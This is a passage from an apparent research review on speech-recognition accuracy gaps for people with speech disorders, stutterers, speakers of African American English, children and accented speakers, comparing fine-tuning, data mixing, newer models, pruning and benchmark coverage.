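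The competition tested only disordered speech, so its results do not show whether fine-tuning made the recognisers worse for everyone else. A developer who wants one product for all users can avoid that risk by mixing the new recordings into the general training data.

### Mixing disordered speech into general training

Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added disordered speech to the training data of Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), a pre-trained recogniser with 2 billion parameters. They repeated the model's training on transcribed speech, combining the usual 100,000 hours or so with 1,158 hours from 1,246 participants in Project Euphonia, Google's collection of disordered speech. The participants had mostly repeated short phrases, such as commands for home devices. No speaker or phrase appeared in both the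 training and test sets.

A sampling weight controlled how often the training software picked a Euphonia recording. The table shows WER by the severity of the speaker's disorder, along with results for typical American English.

| Weight | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none added) | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
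| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

A weight of 0.1 worked best. If the original collections' weights summed to 1, Euphonia supplied about 9% of the training examples at that weight, although it made up about 1% of the hours. WER fell by about a third at every level of severity, and recognition of typical speech did not get worse. In conversations with 29 other people with speech disorders, WER fell by 26%, so the benefit extended beyond repeated phrases.

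Giving the disordered speech too much weight harmed recognition more for people with speech disorders than for typical speakers. At a weight of 10, people with mild disorders had a higher WER than if Google had added no disordered speech. The recogniser had probably begun to memorise the phrases that participants repeated.

The absolute gap between severe and mild disorders shrank from 37.4 points to 24, but the WER ratio hardly moved, from 4.5 to 4.3.

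Tobin and colleagues also separated the effect of the added recordings from that of a better recogniser. They tested USM and an older transducer with 140 million parameters, each trained with and without Euphonia speech, on the same 1,134 test recordings.

| | Older transducer | USM |
|---|---|---|
| Without Euphonia speech | 38.2% | 28.8% |
| With Euphonia speech | 26.4% | 17.5% |

The recordings lowered WER by 11 to 12 points with either recogniser, and USM's WER was about 9 points lower than the transducer's with or without them. On this test, the new data and the better recogniser contributed similar amounts. Together they reduced WER from 38.2% to 17.5%, so attributing the whole reduction to the recordings would make their effect look almost twice as large as it was.

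The balance between existing and added recordings also matters in a recogniser with an LLM decoder. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training one on a mixture of 30% Euphonia and 70% LibriSpeech. The recogniser did much better on disordered speech, with little loss on LibriSpeech, but when trained on either collection alone it generalised extremely poorly.

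### Stuttering

Recordings of people who stutter are a small part of both projects. Stuttering was the listed cause for 50 of the 1,246 speakers in Google's training set, and the competition's collection included seven people with extremely long runs of stuttering. Neither team reports a separate WER for this group.

Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested Whisper on podcasts with people who stutter. The model did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, and worst when speakers repeated a sound, as in the paper's title. These repetitions led to hallucinations more than 20% of the time. Sridhar and Wu did not add stuttered speech to the training set, so their study does not show how much adding recordings would help.

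### African American English and machine-made transcripts

For AAE, Google used a cheaper approach than recording new speakers. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) searched the company's existing anonymised spoken queries for AAE. Their method had four steps.

1. They trained a classifier to tell AAE from other English. The examples of AAE were about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube, and the examples of other English came from Common Voice and YouTube.
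2. They ran the classifier on untranscribed queries from two areas, the American South and the 70 largest metropolitan areas, and kept those it scored at 0.7 or higher. This gave 8.4 million queries, or 1.8% of the untranscribed total.
3. A larger recogniser, called a teacher, transcribed these queries.
4. They fine-tuned a smaller recogniser on the queries and the teacher's transcripts.

Machine-made transcripts allow training on far more speech than people could transcribe, but the smaller recogniser also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mistranscribes a feature of AAE, its transcripts will reinforce the error. People transcribed the test queries, so the WER is not measured against the teacher's output.

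Google used CORAAL only to find other recordings to train on. This had an advantage over training on CORAAL directly, because Google's recogniser learned from queries, the same kind of speech it would later have to transcribe. Training Whisper directly on CORAAL made it far worse at transcribing a documentary about Princeville.

On the main test, WER for AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0% while WER for mainstream speech stayed at 5.2%, so the gap shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8. Garg and colleagues also compared two- and three-word sequences that occurred in both groups' queries, to hold the wording constant. WER on these fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for AAE and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for mainstream speech. The improvement therefore extended to pronunciation, although a quarter of the narrowing on these sequences came from slightly worse recognition of mainstream speech.

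The same classifier chose the AAE queries for both training and testing, so speakers whose AAE differs from the classifier's examples may be missing from both. The researchers recommend testing on speech selected in another way. The classifier found 95% of the AAE in a hand-checked set of 100 queries, but only 31% in a larger set.

Even so, this work provides rare evidence about what a company's training set contains. Only 5% of the queries in Google's original set came from southern states, and the classifier labelled 2% of those as AAE. This is consistent with the shortage that Koenecke and colleagues suspected, though the true share may be higher because the classifier can miss a lot of AAE.

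### Hours added and errors removed

For the comparisons that kept the same recogniser, the amount of added speech does not predict the cut in errors.

| Speech added | Recogniser | Test speech | Relative cut in WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 hours, children | Parakeet | same collections | 47% |
| 283 hours, children | Parakeet | other collections | 4% |
| 290 hours, speech disorders | Whisper | same collection | 41% |
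| 1,158 hours, speech disorders | USM | same collection | 33% |
| 1,158 hours, speech disorders | USM | conversation | 26% |
| 8.4 million queries, AAE | Google's transducer | same kind of queries | 8% |

Adding almost the same amount of child speech cut Parakeet's errors by 47% in one case and 4% in the other. The similarity between the test speech and the added speech mattered more than the number of hours. The cut for African American English was small, but that recogniser started with a word error rate of 6.5%, far below the others, and was trained on transcripts that no person had checked.

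Error rates remain high for the youngest children and people with severe disorders. After fine-tuning, both Parakeet and Qwen3-ASR still got about a third of the words wrong for children aged 3 to 4. In Google's study, about a third of the words were also wrong for people with severe disorders. Google's test included nobody with a "profound" disorder, the most serious category, and its training data included only 18 such speakers.

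The Speech Accessibility Project also has a shortage of severe cases. Clinicians rated its speakers' intelligibility on a seven-point scale, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) reports that the ratings are heavily concentrated at the mildest level. Results also varied widely between individuals. The winning system's WER for speakers with Parkinson's disease averaged 9.6%, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

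Recognisers also make more errors on younger children's speech in other languages. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a recogniser for Bambara, a language of Mali, cut WER on reading by children under ten from 56% to 29%, but WER remained much lower for older children. Poor recordings are another obstacle. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), a fine-tuned Whisper had a WER of 5.46% on Dutch children in the Jasmin collection, but the best recogniser on a noisier collection had a WER of 70%.

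For some people, a personal recogniser works better than a general one. Google fine-tuned versions of the older transducer on each person's own speech, and in the test with 1,134 recordings these had a WER of 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for USM with Euphonia speech. But each user has to record enough speech first, which can be exhausting or impossible for someone whose condition affects stamina, reading or movement. The recogniser may also become less accurate if the condition progresses and the person's voice changes.

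### Consent, cost and control

Training a model takes few resources compared with collecting and transcribing speech. DrivenData's transcription work ran from May 2025 to July 2026, whereas Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that the best competition entries cost $50 to $250 in computing. They think more recordings of younger children, certain dialects and noisy settings are the most direct way to improve recognition further. Transcribing disordered speech can require experts. Speech-language pathologists transcribed Google's test conversations because untrained listeners may not understand the speakers.

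Consent also limits who can use the recordings. The people who recorded speech for Project Euphonia did not agree to public release, so Google cannot share their recordings and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same data. The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings only with applicants who sign an agreement and whose plans fit its aims. For the 2025 competition, the organisers kept the test speech on a private server and ran the entrants' recognisers there.

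Children's voices raise similar concerns. A DrivenData talk at SciPy (2026), a conference on scientific computing, lists privacy and the risk of identifying a child among the difficulties. DrivenData withheld the most sensitive audio from competitors and used it only to retrain the winning designs itself. Other developers can therefore download a recogniser trained on those recordings, but they can't use the recordings to train or test their own.

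Control of the recordings matters to communities as well as individuals. In its 2023 work, Google used a classifier to label users' queries as AAE. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., later worked with Google to record about 600 hours of AAE from volunteers in many states, and kept ownership of the recordings.

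## Whether newer models trained on broader data narrow the gap

Many of the recognisers in the experiments above were trained on a few hundred or a few thousand hours of speech. Developers now use far more, from 680,000 hours of captioned web audio for Whisper to about 40 million hours for the encoder of Qwen3-ASR. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues write in *Connecting the Dots* that researchers often treat gaps between groups as a problem that larger, more general models will correct.

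Training on broader data could narrow the gap because web audio comes from more people, rooms, microphones and situations than audiobooks do, even if the developer never looks for a particular accent. When a group is missing from the training data, the first hours of its speech lower its WER much more than later hours do. A very large collection probably supplies those first hours for many groups at once, so errors should fall most for the groups that had the most.

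"Narrowing the gap" can mean that every group's WER falls, that the absolute gap between groups falls, or that the WER ratio falls.

### Whisper on unfamiliar recordings

In their 2022 paper on Whisper, Radford and colleagues gave early evidence that broader training data reduces errors on unfamiliar kinds of speech. They compared a large Whisper model with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. On 13 other English test sets, which included phone calls, meetings and accented speech, the wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper had not been fine-tuned on any of these sets. A recogniser trained on one source can therefore match one trained on many when tested on that source, yet make far more errors on other speech.

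CORAAL was one of the 13 datasets. On short clips from its interviews, WER was 35.6% with wav2vec 2.0 and 16.2% with Whisper. This drop of 19.4 points exceeded the average of 16.5, so errors fell more than usual on speech that recognisers had handled badly. The relative reduction, however, was 54%, almost exactly the average for all 13 datasets.

Radford and colleagues reported only an average across CORAAL's sites and did not compare it with results from similar interviews of white speakers. Their results therefore show that Whisper made fewer errors on AAE, but not whether the gap narrowed.

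### Ethnic groups in nine recognisers

In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues published a test that compares speaker groups. They ran nine open models on about 43,000 recordings of smart-speaker commands from Fair-Speech and read sentences from version 24 of Common Voice. One model was a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser that was trained on audiobooks and outputs characters directly. Three were versions of Whisper, and five had an LLM decoder.

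All nine models had word error rates (WERs) between 1.5% and 3.5% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On Fair-Speech, WERs ranged from 4.73% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B to 32.15% for the wav2vec 2.0 model, which had scored 1.79% on LibriSpeech. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 7.79% on Fair-Speech.

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with every model. The last column compares their WER with that of whichever group had the lowest.

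| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio, Black to white | Ratio, highest to lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.77 | 4.04 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 1.26 | 3.28 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.09 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.68 | 3.68 |
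| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.38 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 points | 1.35 | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.60 | 2.28 |

Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate (WER) for Black and white speakers, and it was the only model whose 95% intervals for the two groups overlapped. But the gap was small partly because the model did badly on white speakers. Its WER for them was more than three times Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's, and nearly three times its own WER for Asian speakers (3.3%). From the smallest Whisper model to the largest, WER fell by 8.3 points for Black speakers but only 1.1 points for white speakers.

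The results by age suggest that Whisper had trouble with particular recordings. Among the age groups, speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) but the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). If many of these speakers were white, that could explain the high WER for white speakers, but Ginjala and colleagues do not report results by age and ethnicity together.

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders do not widen racial gaps, because Granite-Speech-8B had the lowest ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates of any accurate model. But the answer depends on which groups are compared, since all five models with LLM decoders had a larger gap between Black and white speakers than Whisper medium or large-v3, both in percentage points and as a ratio.

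Small differences between these ratios are also unreliable. The ratios of 2.28 for Granite-Speech-8B and 3.03 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B differ by 0.75, just under the threshold of 0.77 from the experiment with random seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues say that everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, but Herron and colleagues report that speakers chose their own words, so differences in wording may contribute to the gaps. The gap for Black speakers remained after Herron and colleagues' matching.

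### Accents and hallucinated text

On Common Voice, Ginjala and colleagues compared six accents that volunteers had reported for themselves.

| Accent | Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 511 | 25.2% | 17.6% | 19.0% | 7.8% |
| African | 51 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| England | 381 | 16.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
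| US | 1,193 | 16.4% | 11.5% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Australian | 98 | 13.2% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 11.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.6% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is the best evidence that newer models trained on broader data narrow the gap. Its WER was 17.4 points lower than the wav2vec 2.0 model's for Indian accents and 7.2 points lower for Canadian ones. The ratio of the worst accent's WER to the best accent's also fell, from 2.13 to 1.82.

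Whisper large-v3 is the best evidence against the idea that newer models trained on broader data narrow the gap. Its word error rate (WER) for Indian accents was higher than that of Whisper small, which has about a sixth as many parameters, and its WER for the worst accent was 5.34 times its WER for the best. The cause was hallucination. Whisper large-v3 inserted 495 extra words in the 511 Indian-accented recordings, containing 5,154 words. Of the inserted words, 43% came from repetition loops, as when the model transcribed a sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over. Another 48% were function words such as "the" and "in", and 9% changed the meaning.

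Counting only wrong and missing words changes the ranking. Whisper small got 14.4% of the words wrong or missed them, Whisper medium 11.7% and Whisper large-v3 9.4%. The larger models therefore recognised Indian-accented speech better, but large-v3 sometimes lost track of the audio and filled the transcript with repeated phrases, which serves users badly. Because of these episodes, the 95% interval for large-v3's WER on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, so the data do not establish that it is worse than Whisper small for these accents in general.

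Ginjala and colleagues attribute the differences in accent gaps among the newest models to how much each one condenses the audio before passing it to the LLM. Among three models of around two billion parameters, the accent ratio was 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR, which condenses the audio least, 2.00 for Canary-Qwen, and 3.30 for Granite-Speech-2B, which condenses it most. The researchers call the design of the audio encoder the "primary lever" for fair recognition.

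The evidence that newer models trained on broader data narrow the gap is thin. The three models come from three companies that used different training sets, and for ethnic groups the order reversed, with Granite-Speech-2B at 2.53 and Qwen3-ASR at 3.03. In the later experiment with random seeds, the seed also affected the ethnic gap far more than the amount of condensing did.

A small gap on clean recordings can also widen in noise. Ginjala and colleagues added background noise to the Common Voice recordings at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. The model's accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96.

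Inserting silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length more than quadrupled Whisper small's WER for African accents but barely changed its WER for Canadian accents. The effect mostly disappeared with longer silences. Inserting silence equal to three quarters of the length lowered Whisper large-v3's WER from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and raised it from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. Only 51 recordings have African accents, so the exact figures for that group mean little. But the results suggest that in models prone to hallucination, which group gets the worst transcripts can depend on pauses and other incidental features of the recording.

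The Common Voice results may also overstate how well the newest models perform. Many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia, a standard part of LLM training data, so an LLM decoder may have been trained on some of them. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that this explains much, partly because the models with LLM decoders kept their advantage when they blanked out parts of the audio.

### Sixteen systems released over four years

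If newer recognisers reliably narrowed the gap, it should have shrunk with each release. Metzger and colleagues tested this with 16 systems that Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google released between October 2021 and November 2025. They chose test recordings that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations:

- the Speech Accent Archive, in which people from many countries read the same paragraph
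- L2-Arctic, in which speakers of six first languages read sentences aloud and describe a picture story in English (counted as two test sets)
- OpenSLR83, with six accents from Britain and Ireland
- ALLSSTAR, in which speakers of many first languages read a story, a human rights declaration and two lists of short sentences (counted as four test sets).

For each of the eight test sets, the researchers took the accent with the highest average WER across the 16 systems and subtracted the WER for mainstream US English, or for southern British English in OpenSLR83. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading the story.

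The gap shrank significantly with newer releases on only two datasets, OpenSLR83 (a correlation of −0.75 between release order and gap size) and the read part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). Even on L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83 the gap grew again over the last few releases, and for the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, it was back to the four-year average of about 9 points.

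The lack of a significant trend on the other six sets does not show that the gap stayed the same. With only 16 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so Metzger and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate decline.

They also measured setbacks, where a later system had a higher WER for an accent than an earlier one. The table gives the average increase across all such pairs of systems, in percentage points.

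| Test set | Accent | Average setback | Average setback, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, picture story | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, story | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 12.2 | 2.3 |
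| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.4 | 2.6 |

Increases in word error rate (WER) from one model to the next were larger for the minority accent on all eight datasets, and significantly larger on six (all but the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83). The largest single increase came with Meta's MMS in 2023, whose WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher on the second sentence list than that of the Whisper version before it.

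Part of this pattern comes from the groups' different starting error rates. If a new system makes 50% more errors for everyone, WER rises by 2 points for a group that started at 4% and by 10 points for a group that started at 20%. The difference on the sentence lists is probably too large for this to explain fully. The comparison is weakest for the picture story because the only mainstream US speech is a single recording of one of the researchers.

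Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. In ten technical reports for these systems, they counted 61 uses of a test set to measure English recognition. Only 12 of these involved a set designed to include several accents, and four of the reports used no such set. A developer who tests every release only on mainstream US English can release a model that has become much worse on Nigerian or Korean accents without knowing. Some developers also test on Common Voice, but most of its English accents are mainstream too, so a drop in accuracy for a small group barely changes the average.

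One objection to this study is that the 16 systems are not successive versions of one product. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper was more accurate on some standard tests. Carnegie Mellon tried to reproduce Whisper with public data in its OWSM models, and Qwen-Audio handles many tasks besides transcription. Someone who wanted the best English transcripts in 2023 could have kept using Whisper, so a poor result for MMS does not mean that recognition of Nkore accents got worse for users.

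Metzger and colleagues reply that they are describing the field as a whole, not comparing training methods. This is a fair defence of their claim that a later release date does not guarantee better recognition of minority accents. It is less helpful for judging whether broader training data narrows the gap, because a later system may be trained on more hours of speech and more languages but no more accented English. A better test of progress would track the gap in the most accurate system available at each date.

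A newer model can be less accurate for some speakers than an older one, even when its average error rate is low. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which was built for transcription, has an average word error rate (WER) of about 5% on a leading public ranking. But its WER for some Cantonese speakers was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the first Whisper release three years earlier.

### More accents in public tests

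Some widely used tests have added accented speech since Metzger and colleagues' study. The most prominent is the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that Srivastav and colleagues maintain. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), two data companies supplied recordings of scripted and conversational English in several accents in May 2026. Hugging Face keeps the recordings private so that developers can't train or tune their models on them.

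An Indian English set and a Hindi set followed, with 4,888 speakers between them (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*). In November 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, ausyeternal and colleagues) announced two more accents.

These additions make it easier for developers to notice the setbacks that Metzger and colleagues describe, but developers still have little incentive to fix them. When Hugging Face added the first private sets, it left them out of the average WER that determines the default ranking, although users can choose to include them. A developer can therefore still top the default ranking without improving on the private sets.

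*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* is a test collection covering more than 100 African accents of English from over ten countries, in settings such as medicine, finance and call centres. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), another test collection, has 690 hours of transcribed speech, including six English accents, six Chinese dialects, and recordings of children and older adults. It reports that leading models and commercial services do significantly worse on this speech than on the usual tests.

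Developers' own reports now include some dialect results, but these rarely show the gap between dialect and standard speech. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, from October 2026, gives an average character error rate of 4.55% on public Chinese dialect tests, compared with 7.15% for Doubao-ASR and 4.61% for a Tencent system. Nine of the 11 test sets in that average required the model to translate dialect speech into Mandarin, so the average reflects translation as well as transcription. The comparison with rival systems also does not show how much worse the model does on dialects than on standard Mandarin.

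### Comparison with human listeners

Some speech is hard for anyone to understand, and no amount of training data would remove the errors it causes. Researchers can estimate this limit by testing people and recognisers on the same recordings. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared current recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. Google's telephony model was the most accurate recogniser. Overall, the recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better.

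These results are preliminary, but they show considerable progress since Feng and colleagues' 2021 audit, in which a Dutch recogniser got about a third of the words wrong when native children read aloud. They also suggest that part of the remaining gap for children and older adults comes from unclear speech, which would be hard for a human to transcribe too.

A recogniser that matches human listeners can still treat groups unequally, because people also find some speakers harder to understand than others. It could also match listeners in the Netherlands on Flemish speech but do worse than listeners in Flanders, who may be more used to it. Huisman and colleagues did not test non-native speech, on which all 12 systems in Zhang and colleagues' Dutch audit did significantly worse.

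### Smaller versions of large models

Companies often shrink models to make them cheaper to run, so many people never use the full version. One method is pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) examines how pruning affects different groups.

Researchers connected a Whisper encoder to an LLM through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the LLM can use. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the projector after each cut on 100 hours of English from Common Voice. The largest encoder, which had 32 layers, produced the following results on Fair-Speech.

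| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 points | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

After the researchers removed eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, but the ratio of their WERs fell slightly because WER nearly doubled for both groups. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points.

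Kolluri and colleagues emphasize the first cut, which removed two layers. It lowered WER overall but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers, so a company that looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. But the researchers trained each version only once, and a change of 0.9 points is much smaller than the differences between random seeds in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. The growth of the gap over all four cuts is much too regular and too large to dismiss as variation between seeds.

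The researchers also fine-tuned the LLM on Common Voice recordings using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This lowered the unpruned model's overall WER from 21.6% to 17.7%, and WER fell for every group. However, the WER ratio between Black and Asian speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20, because the groups the model already recognised well improved more.

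On Common Voice, removing eight layers widened the gap between US accents and Indian and South Asian accents from 4.7 to 7.0 points, while the ratio hardly changed (1.42 before and 1.39 after). The effect on ethnic groups therefore does not hold generally. The system is also much less accurate than a commercial product, with a WER of 21.6% even before pruning. A company that prunes a more accurate model might see smaller changes, but it would have to check each group to find out.

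### Errors, absolute gaps and ratios

Ginjala and colleagues' results let us check each claim separately. The next table compares their eight newer models with the wav2vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks. The gap and ratio compare the groups with the highest and lowest WER.

| | WER of each group | Absolute gap | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ethnic groups | lower with all eight | smaller with all eight | larger with all eight |
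| Six accents | lower with all eight | smaller with six | smaller with two |

The evidence that errors have fallen for everyone is strong. No ethnic group or accent in this test had fewer errors with the older model, and Whisper's results on 13 test sets also support this conclusion. Some releases, such as MMS and Microsoft's Dutch recogniser, are exceptions, but a user who can choose among current models will almost certainly get fewer errors than a few years ago.

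Absolute gaps have usually fallen too, though less consistently. The gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest error rates shrank from 15.3 points to between 5.7 and 14. The accent gap fell from 13.4 points to 3.6 with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B but rose to 15.4 with Whisper large-v3. Metzger and colleagues found a clear decline on only two of their eight test sets, and some gaps remained at 10 to 20 points in the latest systems.

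The evidence does not show that ratios have generally fallen. The ethnic ratio rose from 1.58 for the older model to between 2.28 and 4.04 for the newer ones. Some of that rise reflects the older model's similarly poor accuracy across groups, since it got at least a quarter of the words wrong for every group. Among the newer models, the five with LLM decoders had a lower range of ratios (2.28 to 3.68) than the three versions of Whisper (3.13 to 4.04), although chance could explain much of that difference.

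Which measure matters depends on how the transcripts are used. Someone who corrects transcripts by hand has less work when there are fewer errors, so a fall in WER from 41.6% to 8.5% is a large benefit even if another group's WER fell further. If an employer ranks job applicants using automatic transcripts of their interviews, relative accuracy matters more, and a group with three times as many errors as another may still be at a disadvantage.

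### Why training data cannot get the credit yet

Where gaps have shrunk, it is unclear how much of the change came from broader training data, because Whisper and Qwen3-ASR differ from the wav2vec 2.0 model in design, size and training method as well as in training data. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data.

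A larger model can narrow the gap without new training data. OpenAI trained Whisper small and Whisper medium on the same 680,000 hours of recordings, but Black speakers' WER on Fair-Speech was 18.6% with the small model and 12.4% with the medium one, and their gap with white speakers shrank from 8.1 points to 2.6.

Results for Whisper large-v3 are harder to interpret because OpenAI also changed the training data. According to its model card, the model was trained on about five million hours of audio, and an earlier version of Whisper transcribed four million of those hours. Its hallucinations on Indian accents could come from errors in those machine transcripts, from the larger decoder or from something else.

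Published totals of training hours do not show how much speech came from each group, so researchers cannot tell from them whether broader data explains a model's results. A model may do well on Indian accents because its developer collected a lot of Indian English, or because its network learns more from a small amount. If a gap remains after training on millions of hours, the group may still be scarce in the data, or adding more of its speech may no longer help much.

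Outside researchers could partly answer this question by training the same model design twice on public data, once from a single source and once from many, with the same number of hours and speakers each time. They would need to train each version with several random seeds and test it on recordings from a source that neither version had used. A company could get a more direct answer by counting the hours from each group in its own training set, as Google did for AAE in its spoken queries, and publishing the counts with each group's WER.
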